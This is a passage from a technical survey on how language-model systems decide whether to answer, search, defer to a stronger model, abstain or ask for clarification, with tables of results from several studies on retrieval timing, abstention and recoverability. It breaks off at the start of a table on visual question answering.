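Marina and colleagues also decide in advance, but without running a language model. They tried 27 features, such as how many people view the Wikipedia pages of the things a question names, how often those names occur in a large body of text, and whether the question asks for a comparison or a count.

FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether to search while the model is writing. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1932", giving the year a probability of 0.3. FLARE searches, has the model rewrite the passage using the results, and continues until another token falls below the threshold. DRAGIN works similarly but ignores common words such as "the", and builds its query from the earlier words that most influenced the uncertain one.

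A simpler option is to let the model answer from memory, compute a confidence score, and search only if the score is low. This is a cascade with a search engine in place of the stronger model.

Finally, the model can call the search engine itself. In the usual loop, described in *Agentic-R* (2026), the model reasons about what information is missing, writes a query, reads the passages, and repeats this until it judges that it has enough to answer. Search-R1 trains models to do this with reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not discourage unnecessary searches. *SAAS* (2026) reviews several methods that discourage them, for example by penalising wasteful calls or by rewarding the model for answering from memory when it can.

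### Thirty-five methods compared

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared eight published systems of these kinds with 27 ordinary uncertainty scores. For each score, they trained a simple classifier to decide when to search. The table gives averages over the six question sets for some of the methods, plus one of Marina and colleagues' rules. Maximum token entropy is the model's highest uncertainty about the next token at any point in its answer.

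| Policy | Accuracy | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 32.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 38.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 37.0% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 40.3% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| DRAGIN | 41.1% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Maximum token entropy | 39.3% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Frequency of names in the question | 38.7% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Ideal chooser | 47.1% | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The plain entropy score came within two points of the best pipeline while using about a third as many model calls and searches. It did slightly better than DRAGIN on single-fact questions (48.9% against 48.1%) but worse on questions that combine several facts (29.7% against 34.0%), probably because it never searches more than once. DRAGIN's trigger was worse than average token entropy at identifying which questions the model could answer unaided, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.58 against 0.62 to 0.74, so DRAGIN's advantage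 does not seem to come from better decisions about when to search.

The published counts of model calls seem too low for some of the uncertainty scores. Lexical similarity, which measures how much several sampled answers resemble one another, is listed at an average of 1.8 calls. That is one call plus one for each search, so the count seems to leave out the calls that generate the samples. Token entropy needs no samples, so its count is accurate.

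Always searching also compares better with the entropy rule than the averages suggest. On four of the six sets, the entropy rule searched for at least 95% of the questions. Because it drafted an answer before each decision, it made about twice as many model calls there as a system that always searches, and its accuracy was at most 0.4 points higher. It saved many searches only on TriviaQA, where it searched for 22% of the questions and scored 65.0%, better than either fixed policy. A rule based only on which set a question came from, with no searches for TriviaQA or MuSiQue, would have averaged 38.9%, enough to achieve more than half of the entropy rule's gain over always searching.

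The savings should be larger with a model that knows more of the answers, or where searching is slow and expensive. The decision rules need to be refitted for new kinds of questions. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained a rule on one set of questions and used it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the system tended to search more often.

### Searching in the middle of reasoning

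Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and may discover only halfway through that they lack a fact. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, built a system for this case, REALM-Retrieve. It divides the reasoning into steps of about 127 tokens and gives each a doubt score, a weighted sum of three signals:

- the model's stated doubt about its current conclusion (weight 0.40)
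- how sparsely or ambiguously the document collection covers the names in the step (0.35)
- disagreement among three alternative continuations, sampled only at critical steps (0.25)

A small network takes this score and the reasoning so far as input and decides whether to search. Guo and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding answer quality and penalizing each search and the time taken. These are the results on MuSiQue for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

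| Method | F1 | Searches | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 48.7 | 0 | 12.4 |
| One search at the start | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| FLARE | 62.3 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

Replacing the doubt score with random numbers lowered F1 by 8.5 points, to 62.7, even though the model made the same 1.8 searches per question. This is the best evidence that timing matters. Searches that interrupted the model while it was still exploring strategies accounted for 31% of the failures, and searches that contradicted sound reasoning accounted for 18%. A version trained on HotpotQA still reached 68.9 on MuSiQue, so the method doesn't depend on having seen the same kind of question.

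These results support timing searches carefully more than the results for Llama 3.1 8B do, but all three test sets consist of questions that need several facts. For the simplest questions, which needed two facts, a single search at the start was often enough. The model also received no reward for abstaining.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

A search engine nearly always returns something, even for a question with no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, January 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, tested how this affects abstention, using 1,188 questions. Half were answerable and half were not, and the two halves were matched for subject and length. The unanswerable questions concern things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contain a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?")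 or omit necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

Nine models answered all the questions from memory, then again with up to ten searches of Wikipedia each. Another language model marked the responses. The table gives the averages.

| Type of question | Right answers, no search | Right answers, search | Correct abstentions, no search | Correct abstentions, search |
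|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing information | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| Overall | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |

With search, accuracy on answerable questions rose by 13.3 percentage points and correct abstention fell by 7.0 points. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%. If right answers and correct abstentions count equally, searching produces more correct responses as long as fewer than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable.

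One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for more than half of the fall in abstention, as its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. The published average without search is also about one percentage point higher than the mean of the nine models' overall figures. Searching weakened abstention only slightly in most of these models. The bigger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without search.

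### Tokens per correctness

To measure wasted effort, Xie and colleagues define *tokens per correctness*, or TPC:

cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

TPC = total cost / number of correct responses

Correct responses include correct abstentions. The weights reflect typical prices for language models and search services. For example, if a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once for each question, each question costs 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200. If half the responses are correct, the TPC is 2,400.

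Search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which writes long researched reports, had the highest TPC at about 38,900, 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high also nearly tripled its TPC, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose by only half a point and its correct abstention fell by 1.2 points.

Xie and colleagues also varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but correct abstention kept falling as the limit rose. Capping searches is therefore an easy safeguard against this decline, although the best cap will depend on the questions.

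People seldom write documents explaining that something is unknown, which is part of the difficulty. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents suggested this, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. The documents may not fully explain this difference, because a question whose search results all point to uncertainty is probably easier to recognise as unanswerable even without them.

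The same six models tried four remedies:

| Remedy | Right answers | Correct abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Add examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add documents saying there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

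Examples in the prompt raised correct abstention by 13.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The gain more than offset the harm from searching, bringing correct abstention above the roughly 52% that these six models had averaged without search or special instructions. Adding documents helped little, perhaps because the search program ranked the additions below ordinary documents. Even with the best remedy, the models answered more than a third of the questions that had no answer.

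GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain from an unanswerable question right after several answerable ones in the same conversation. A run of unanswerable questions did not have this effect.

### Whether the passages contain enough to answer

Even when a question has an answer, the search may not find it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieved text sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. Google's account of the work, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), uses this example: which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number? A passage that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient, while one that explains what a 404 error means is insufficient even though it is closely related to the question.

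This definition can be applied without knowing the correct answer, so a system can check sufficiency while it runs. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched theirs 93% of the time. They then used the model to label larger question sets, including MuSiQue, where 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text even though the passages were part of the published set.

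Retrieval made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is intended, because the retrieved text supplied answers. But Google's small model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any text and to 66.1% when the text was insufficient to answer them. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of related text makes a model more confident.

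More recently, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, asked systems to check 300 claims using only passages that people had written about other claims. The systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of them. This is much better than Gemma's result, but wholly unrelated passages are easier to dismiss than ones that nearly answer the question. In the main test, which included useful evidence, larger models declined to decide far more often than a small one and were no more accurate when they did decide.

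Abstaining whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would be too strict, because the models Joren and colleagues tested still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases. Often the model had learned the answer in training. Sometimes the text supplied one missing fact and the model's training supplied the rest. For example, a passage might name the actresses in a film, and the model might have learned which of them had a part in a certain television series. Other correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions or at the meaning of an ambiguous question, and a few were marking errors.

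Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression, and had the model abstain when the resulting score fell below a threshold. At the same coverage, this raised accuracy among the answers it gave by up to about 10 points compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain was for Gemma on HotpotQA at low coverage. The label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue, where it got only 18.4% of the questions right.

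### Measuring uncertainty after retrieval

Retrieval changes a model's confidence as well as its answers, so a threshold set for answers from memory may not suit answers based on documents. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured this change with a form of conformal prediction that returns a set of options instead of abstaining, where a larger set means more uncertainty. The researchers converted eight tasks into multiple-choice questions and used questions with known answers to choose a probability cut-off. The set contains every option above the cut-off, which is chosen so that the set includes the right option about 90% of the time. For example, if the options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 and the cut-off is 0.2, the set contains the first two.

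These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B with a single ordinary search:

| Task | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | Set size, no search | Set size, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 21% | 76% | 4.64 | 2.46 |
| Scientific claims | 45% | 70% | 2.59 | 1.94 |
| Health claims | 45% | 54% | 2.62 | 2.65 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 34% | 40% | 3.48 | 3.54 |
| Short programming tasks | 88% | 86% | 1.66 | 1.69 |

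Where search improved accuracy a lot, the model's uncertainty also fell. On health claims and mathematics, accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points, but the sets stayed about the same size, so the model's probabilities had not become more decisive. Simple pipelines generally had the best combination of accuracy and small sets. More elaborate ones did no better on average, and no method was best on every task.

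Nguyen and colleagues then added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that each search returned. This made most methods less accurate and less certain on the repository questions and on claims from conversations. It had little effect on the short programming tasks, which the model could already do from memory.

### Passages that are wrong

The definition of sufficient context does not require the text to be true, so a sufficiency check would accept a passage that names the wrong laboratory.

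Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small open models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) in August 2026. Each question came with good passages in one condition and with related passages that lacked the answer in another. For the misleading condition, Setiawan took a good passage and replaced the correct answer with a false one of the same type. For instance, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer. The altered passage appeared among four others that lacked the answer, so only abstaining counted as correct.

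The models followed five policies. Three were prompts: one that did not mention abstention, one that told the model to abstain if the text was insufficient, and one that also told it to reason step by step about whether the text was sufficient. The other two also had the model answer from memory. In the conflict check, the system abstained if the model was at least 50% confident in that answer and the answer differed from the one based on the passages. In the contradiction check, the system abstained if a separate model found that any passage contradicted a confident answer from memory.

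The table gives averages over the three models and two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The last column gives the share of questions that each policy declined, among those the model answered correctly from good passages under the second prompt.

| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, evidence good | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
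| No mention of abstention | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Told to abstain | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Told to reason first | under 1% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Given a simple instruction to abstain, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions when it was misleading. They repeated the false name in 63% of those answers and gave the correct one in only 3%. Reasoning step by step made little difference, because the text did contain enough for an answer.

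The two checks caught many more of the altered passages but also discarded a third to a half of the correct answers. Memory was a weak standard because the models could answer only 12.0% of the altered questions correctly without passages. A disagreement between memory and text therefore gave little indication of which was wrong. The contradiction check also failed when the model's memory contained the same false answer as the passage.

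Altered passages were less effective on HotpotQA, where the models told to abstain answered about 20% of the questions, compared with 63% on Natural Questions. Setiawan attributes this to HotpotQA questions linking several facts, so that changing one name often leaves a visible mismatch between them.

Setiawan did not test large models or searches that return conflicting sources. In a real search, a second source might expose a false passage, and Setiawan suggests that a system could check whether passages agree or run a second, independent search. Both would add work for each question, and neither would help if the sources had copied the same mistake.

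## Choosing among all four actions at once

A second search, a check for conflicting passages and a call to a stronger model can each turn a wrong answer into a right one, but they all take time and money. A system that can answer, retrieve, defer or abstain has to compare these actions on one scale, using the chance of being right after each action, the penalty for an error, and the time and money the action takes.

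### Points for each action

Chow's points (1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention) already provide most of the scale. If action a leads to a right answer with probability p and has price c, its expected value is

value of a = p − λ(1 − p) − c

The price of a search is measured in the same points as the score for an answer. If a right answer scores 1 point and is worth 10 cents to the system's owner, a search priced at 0.05 points costs half a cent, which includes any value the owner puts on the user's wait.

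The table compares two invented questions with λ = 3.

| Action | Price | Question A: chance of being right | Question A: value | Question B: chance of being right | Question B: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Retrieve | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| Call the strong model | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.74 | −0.24 |
| Abstain | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

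The system should send question A to the strong model and abstain on question B. The model's own confidence is 0.70 on both, so a confidence threshold can't separate them, as in a two-model cascade. If half of all questions were like A and half like B, the best fixed policy would be to retrieve every time, which would earn an average of 0.09 points. Choosing the correct action for each question would earn an average of 0.20.

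The best action also depends on the penalty λ. For question A, retrieval is best when λ is below 2, the strong model is best between 2 and 7, and abstaining is best above 7. A larger penalty at first justifies using more resources to get a more reliable answer, but above 7 even the strong model isn't reliable enough.

The formula reduces to Chow's rule when the only options are answering directly and abstaining, and to the deferral rule for two-model cascades when there are two models and no abstention. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that help may become less valuable as an agent proceeds, because an expert can't always undo what the agent has already done.

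The table treats each action as final, which undervalues retrieval. A system that searches can still abstain if the results are poor. Suppose for question B, half the searches find a clear passage and raise the chance of being right to 0.94, while the other half find nothing useful and leave it at 0.50. The average chance of being right is still 0.72. But if the system can tell the two cases apart, it can answer in the good case, scoring an average of 0.76 points, and abstain in the bad one, scoring 0. Searching is then worth 0.5 × 0.76 − 0.05 = 0.33, instead of −0.17.

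All these values depend on probabilities that the system has to estimate. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) handles unreliable estimates by computing a range of probabilities for each answer and applying Chow's threshold to the lowest. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts, Llama answered 54% of the questions at a penalty of 0.5, and 93% of those answers were right. At that penalty, an answer is worth giving if its chance of being right is above one third, so the method probably withheld many answers that would have earned points.

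### Leaving the arithmetic to the model

A developer could state the penalties for each action and for wrong answers in the prompt and let the model choose. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models and 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or from an expert, but the model lost points for consulting the expert. At the largest penalty, even a right answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points or less, while its own wrong answer scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of the questions.

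The models also paid little attention to the expert's accuracy. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests for help by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6 points. In a separate test with stated accuracies and costs, the models picked the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. This rose to 83.4% to 99.7% when the prompt gave the expected score of each action.

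You et al. had eight models choose whether to answer each of 2,000 trivia questions or ask the larger Qwen3-32B. A short program that picked the action with the higher expected score earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The program did just as well when it used a model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each answer, so the gain came from calculating expected scores correctly.

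*Act or Escalate?* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected loss from an error before deciding whether to act or ask for help. The model's decisions were nearly perfect when the prompt stated how accurate its predictions were. When the prompt left out that figure, the model made one up and decided correctly about 84% of the time.

### Confidence and recoverability

To choose an action other than answering, a system needs both its confidence in its current answer and an estimate of whether the other action would fix that answer. In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) studied part of this problem by having systems retry questions they had declined. The researcher Nicholas Kashani Motlagh calls the second quantity *recoverability* in a blog post, *Why LLMs Need Reject Options*. It depends on the system, because a question may be recoverable with one search engine and document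 collection but not with another.

Li, Yan and Käfer (2026), in *RASER*, measured how many questions more searching could repair. Six models answered questions that require several facts, first with a single search and then with three more expensive methods. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Already right after one search | Improved by a more expensive method | Small or unclear gain | No method helped |
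|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 14% | 19% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 31B | 48% | 20% | 13% | 19% |
| Mistral Small 119B | 37% | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 38% | 8% | 27% |

Ideally, a low confidence score would identify the questions that one search leaves unanswered, but it wouldn't show which of them are worth more searching. Reasoning failures also differ in whether further attempts help. Of 1,423 failures in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026), trying again was enough for 43%, nothing worked for 20%, and the choice of remedy mattered only for the remaining 37%.

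RASER predicts the score each search method would achieve and subtracts a penalty for the tokens it would use. In one example, the question was who married the author of *Young Man Luther*, and the model's answer after one search was "I don't know". RASER predicted scores of −0.04 for stopping there, 0.33 for searching again with a linking name, and 0.36 for repeated searches. A penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens reduced these to −0.16, −0.05 and −0.07. The second option now scored highest, so RASER chose to search again with the linking name, Erik Erikson, which led to the right answer, Joan Erikson.

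A simpler version chooses only between stopping and searching with a linking name. Averaged over the published results, it kept about 40% of the accuracy gain from always using the linking search, while using about 15% of the extra tokens. Neither version can abstain, even though up to 27% of the questions could not be answered by any of the methods.

*Reject or Refine?* (2026), an earlier manuscript on Kashani Motlagh's site, focuses on abstention. It tests whether a signal can separate questions that retrieval would rescue from those it would not. On 41,145 test cases, scores based on token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.55 and never led the system to abstain. A small classifier that took the question as input was better but still weak, with an AUROC of 0.68, and it rejected about half of the questions it should have.

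### When a revision helps

Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, tested recoverability directly. Llama 3.1 8B drafted answers to 25,870 questions from memory. The system then retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each question and had to decide whether to return the draft or let the model revise it. For the experiment, the researchers generated and marked both versions of every answer. They define recoverability as

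recoverability = P(repair) − P(harm)

A repair turns a wrong draft into a right answer, and a harm does the reverse. In one harmful revision, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. A retrieved passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model switched to that name.

Revision repaired 9% to 13% of drafts and harmed about 3%, depending on the search method. The researchers trained a model to predict these effects from the question, draft and passages. Its decisions were 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate than always revising, which closed 36% to 41% of the gap to an ideal chooser. It still allowed 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions.

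Predicting only whether the draft was right achieved much of the same gain. The recoverability model was better by 0.2 to 0.7 points on average, and only one of the three differences was statistically reliable. When the researchers gave it passages retrieved for a different question, its advantage over always revising dropped to about 0.2 points. Its predictions therefore depended on the evidence, so a system has to search before it can estimate recoverability this way.

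The choice of alternatives mattered more than the choice of prediction target. Llama also wrote a fresh answer from the passages without seeing the draft. The table gives accuracy for each policy.

| Search method | Always keep the draft | Always revise | Always answer afresh | Learned choice: draft or revision | Ideal choice: draft or revision | Learned choice: draft or fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
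| By meaning | 47.4% | 53.7% | 49.1% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| By keyword | 47.4% | 54.6% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| By keyword, then reranked | 47.4% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 61.1% |

Fresh answers were less accurate than revisions overall, but they were right more often when the draft was wrong. Choosing imperfectly between the draft and a fresh answer therefore beat choosing perfectly between the draft and its revision. Adding revision as a third option gave no further gain. A developer who tested only revision would have concluded that it was valuable, although writing a fresh answer from the same passages made it redundant.

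### A test with criteria fixed in advance

*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (Lee, Sung and colleagues, September 2026) tested a policy that could retrieve, answer from memory or abstain. The researchers fixed the policy's settings and four pass criteria before running it, and would claim success only if it met all four.

The policy gave each question two scores. One was the similarity between the retrieval-based answer and the retrieved text. The other was the average token probability of the answer from memory, minus a penalty that depended on the model's prior knowledge of the document collection. The policy converted both scores to ranks, chose the answer with the higher score, and abstained if both scores were low, or if both were high and nearly tied.

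The policy passed two criteria and failed two. On questions about scientific and technical documents, Llama 3.1 8B with this policy answered 80.9% and got 72.5% of those right. When it always retrieved, it answered every question and got 80.6% right. The policy therefore produced right answers to 59% of all questions and wrong answers to 22%, compared with 81% and 19% for always retrieving, so it scores worse whatever the penalty for an error.

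The policy had almost nothing to gain from answering from memory. Lee and colleagues measured how accurate Llama and three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters would be if they always made the better choice between memory and retrieval. Retrieval alone reached 99.3% to 99.8% of that accuracy. The models answered only 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions correctly from memory but incorrectly with retrieval.

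The confidence signal was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81 for predicting whether an answer from memory was right. But even a perfect signal could hardly have improved the choice between memory and retrieval. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write the questions from the same passages that the search could retrieve, so finding the right passage nearly always supplied the answer. They limit their conclusion to this kind of task, excluding settings where retrieval is weaker or the answer combines several documents.

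### Checking the headroom first

Lee and colleagues recommend measuring how much a chooser could improve results before building one, much as Pishehvar and colleagues do for cascades. A developer can run every available action on a few hundred questions, grade the answers, and compare the average value of an ideal chooser with that of the best fixed policy.

For accuracy with two actions, there is a shortcut. If switching from one action to the other repairs a share R of the answers and harms a share H, then

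headroom = the smaller of R and H

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues give an example of two systems in which revising every draft raises accuracy by 3 points. The first repairs 3% of drafts and harms none, so it should always revise, and choosing when to revise would gain nothing. The second repairs 13% and harms 10%, so revising only the drafts that would improve would add 10 points over always revising.

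Measuring accuracy alone ignores what a system could gain by abstaining. With λ = 3, always retrieving on the technical documents scores 0.806 − 3 × 0.194 = 0.22 points per question. Withholding every wrong answer would raise this to 0.81. A developer working with these documents therefore has more to gain from detecting wrong retrieval-based answers than from choosing between memory and retrieval, although no real filter will catch them all.

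Headroom tends to be large when the actions fail on different questions, as Llama's drafts and fresh answers did. It is also likely to be large when a product's documents cover only some of the questions it receives, or when an expensive action is often unnecessary. If many questions have no answer, a high penalty for errors makes abstention valuable, especially since searching can make models slightly less likely to abstain.

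Choosing among actions helps little when one action is nearly always best. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model got 5.0% right unaided, 60.0% when it could ask for passages from the questions' cited sources, and 72.0% when it always received them. It also gave more wrong answers when it could choose whether to ask, 54 compared with 34 when it always received the passages.

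*Cognitive Friction* (2026) describes a controller that estimates whether a search is worthwhile and then answers or defers. It scored 2.20, against 5.33 for always retrieving. The experiment was meant to check that the controller used all its actions, so the scores don't show whether the method can work. On five questions, the controller skipped the search because five sampled answers agreed, but the agreed answer was wrong each time.

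Routers may fail to improve accuracy even when a substantial gain is possible. Jin and colleagues compared combinations of written instructions, error feedback and models on nine benchmarks. The best fixed combination in their comparison scored 45.3%. Choosing the best combination for each task on one run and scoring that choice on the other runs gave 49.2%, so the possible gain was not just luck. But two routers that chose a combination for each task scored only 39.4% and 40.1%.

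Choosing a model once for each benchmark worked better. The researchers tried Qwen3.5-9B and a stronger model on 20 marked tasks from each benchmark, then used whichever did better for the rest. This scored 57.4 and cost 36% less than always using GPT-5.6-sol, which scored 53.5. A developer whose product handles a few distinct kinds of question can make the same comparison for each kind before trying to choose question by question.

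### Asking the user to clarify

Some questions are ambiguous, and neither a search nor a stronger model can supply what the user meant. Asking the user to clarify is then a fifth action, with a penalty for the time and patience it requires.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Suppose the user is equally likely to mean either, and the model has a 0.95 chance of being right once the film is specified. Answering for one film without asking is right 47.5% of the time and scores −1.10 with λ = 3. If the penalty for asking is 0.20, asking first scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

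A system should ask for the information that would most improve its decision, which may not be where its uncertainty is greatest. In the ibuprofen example, it might lack the person's age and location, but the name of their blood pressure tablets would probably help more. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a rule that picks the question with the largest expected information gain and asks it only if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking.

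In October 2026, Tang and colleagues proposed choosing between answering, clarifying and abstaining by counting the valid answers that a particular model knows. Their method, CircleClar, needs only the model's text output:

1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers to the question.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only that answer fits.
3. Have the model answer the rewritten question several times, and keep the original answer if it comes back often enough.
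4. Abstain if no answers remain, give the answer if there is one, and ask the user to clarify if there are more.

The researchers tested four models on 1,000 ambiguous questions and a carefully checked set of 100. In most cases, CircleClar chose the right action more reliably than the alternatives. Putting the same decision rule in a prompt gave little consistent improvement over a general instruction to answer, clarify or abstain. Listing and checking the answers therefore seems to matter, but these steps take many more model calls than a single prompt.

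These results depend on the researchers' decision to count answering as the right action when a model knew only one of the valid answers. That is reasonable if the model has never heard of the other film, but a model may know that both films exist and know the voice actor in only one. With the same numbers as before, asking which film the user means, and abstaining if it is the other one, scores 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.20, while answering at once still scores −1.10. The researchers acknowledge that their count leaves out readings a model recognises but can't answer.

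CircleClar can also keep a false answer if the model repeats it consistently.

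## Models that see images and video

A model may be unable to answer a question about a photograph because the photograph doesn't show enough. Suppose the person who asked about ibuprofen sends a picture of their blood pressure tablets to a *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text. If the name on the box is blurred or out of the frame, a clearer photograph would help but a search wouldn't. If the model can read "ramipril" but hasn't learned how it interacts with ibuprofen, a search would help instead. Both problems can occur together, and a low confidence score doesn't distinguish between them.

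*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) sorted 926 unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs by why they couldn't be answered. In 52% of them the relevant detail was too small, and in 44% something hid it. Details outside the frame and unreadable text each accounted for about 11%, and in 9.5% the photograph didn't contain the object. Under 2% required outside knowledge. Some questions had more than one problem. A language model wrote the questions, so the shares may differ for pictures that people take themselves.

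### Selective visual question answering

In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) applied selective prediction to questions about images. Their test set, VQA v2, has ten human answers to each question, and a model's answer earns full credit if it matches at least four of them and partial credit if it matches one to three. The best of their four models, CLIP-ViL, had an accuracy of 70%.

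The first confidence score was the model's highest answer probability. The second came from a selector, a small trained network much like a hidden-state probe. The selector uses the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer to predict how much credit the answer would earn. The table shows how many questions CLIP-ViL could answer within each error limit.

| Error limit | Highest probability | Trained selector | Perfect selector |
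|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 34.1% | 37.9% | 71.9% |
| 10% | 54.0% | 55.8% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 87.5% |

The selector made a large difference only at the strictest limit. These coverages are the best that any threshold could have achieved in hindsight, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

A selector given only the question still covered 76% of questions at the 20% limit, because some kinds of question are harder than others. At the 1% limit it covered 0.02%, and a selector given only the image covered none. Predicting which answers are almost certainly right requires using the question and image together.

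### Gathering more clues before abstaining

A model may be unsure of an answer but sure of details that support it. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, give the example of a model that says a floor has tiles of two colours, with low confidence. Asked which colours they are, it confidently answers red and white. Their method, ReCoVERR, looks for such clues before it abstains. For an error limit r, it works as follows:

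1. The vision-language model answers the question. If its confidence reaches the usual threshold, the system releases the answer.
2. Otherwise the system turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "The floor has tiles of two colours". An object detector and a captioning model supply some general facts about the image.
3. A language model writes follow-up questions, and the vision-language model answers them. The system keeps an answer as a clue only if its confidence is at least 1 − r.
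4. A second language model estimates how probable the original statement is if the clue is true and if it is false. The system discards the clue if the two probabilities are nearly the same.
5. If the remaining clues together make the statement probable enough, the system releases the original answer. If not, it asks more questions, and it abstains after a fixed number of rounds.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on 1,075 questions from A-OKVQA, which require common sense or outside knowledge as well as the image. The table compares the method with a plain threshold, using the models' confidence scores without further calibration.

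| Model and error limit | Threshold: coverage | Threshold: errors | ReCoVERR: coverage | ReCoVERR: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
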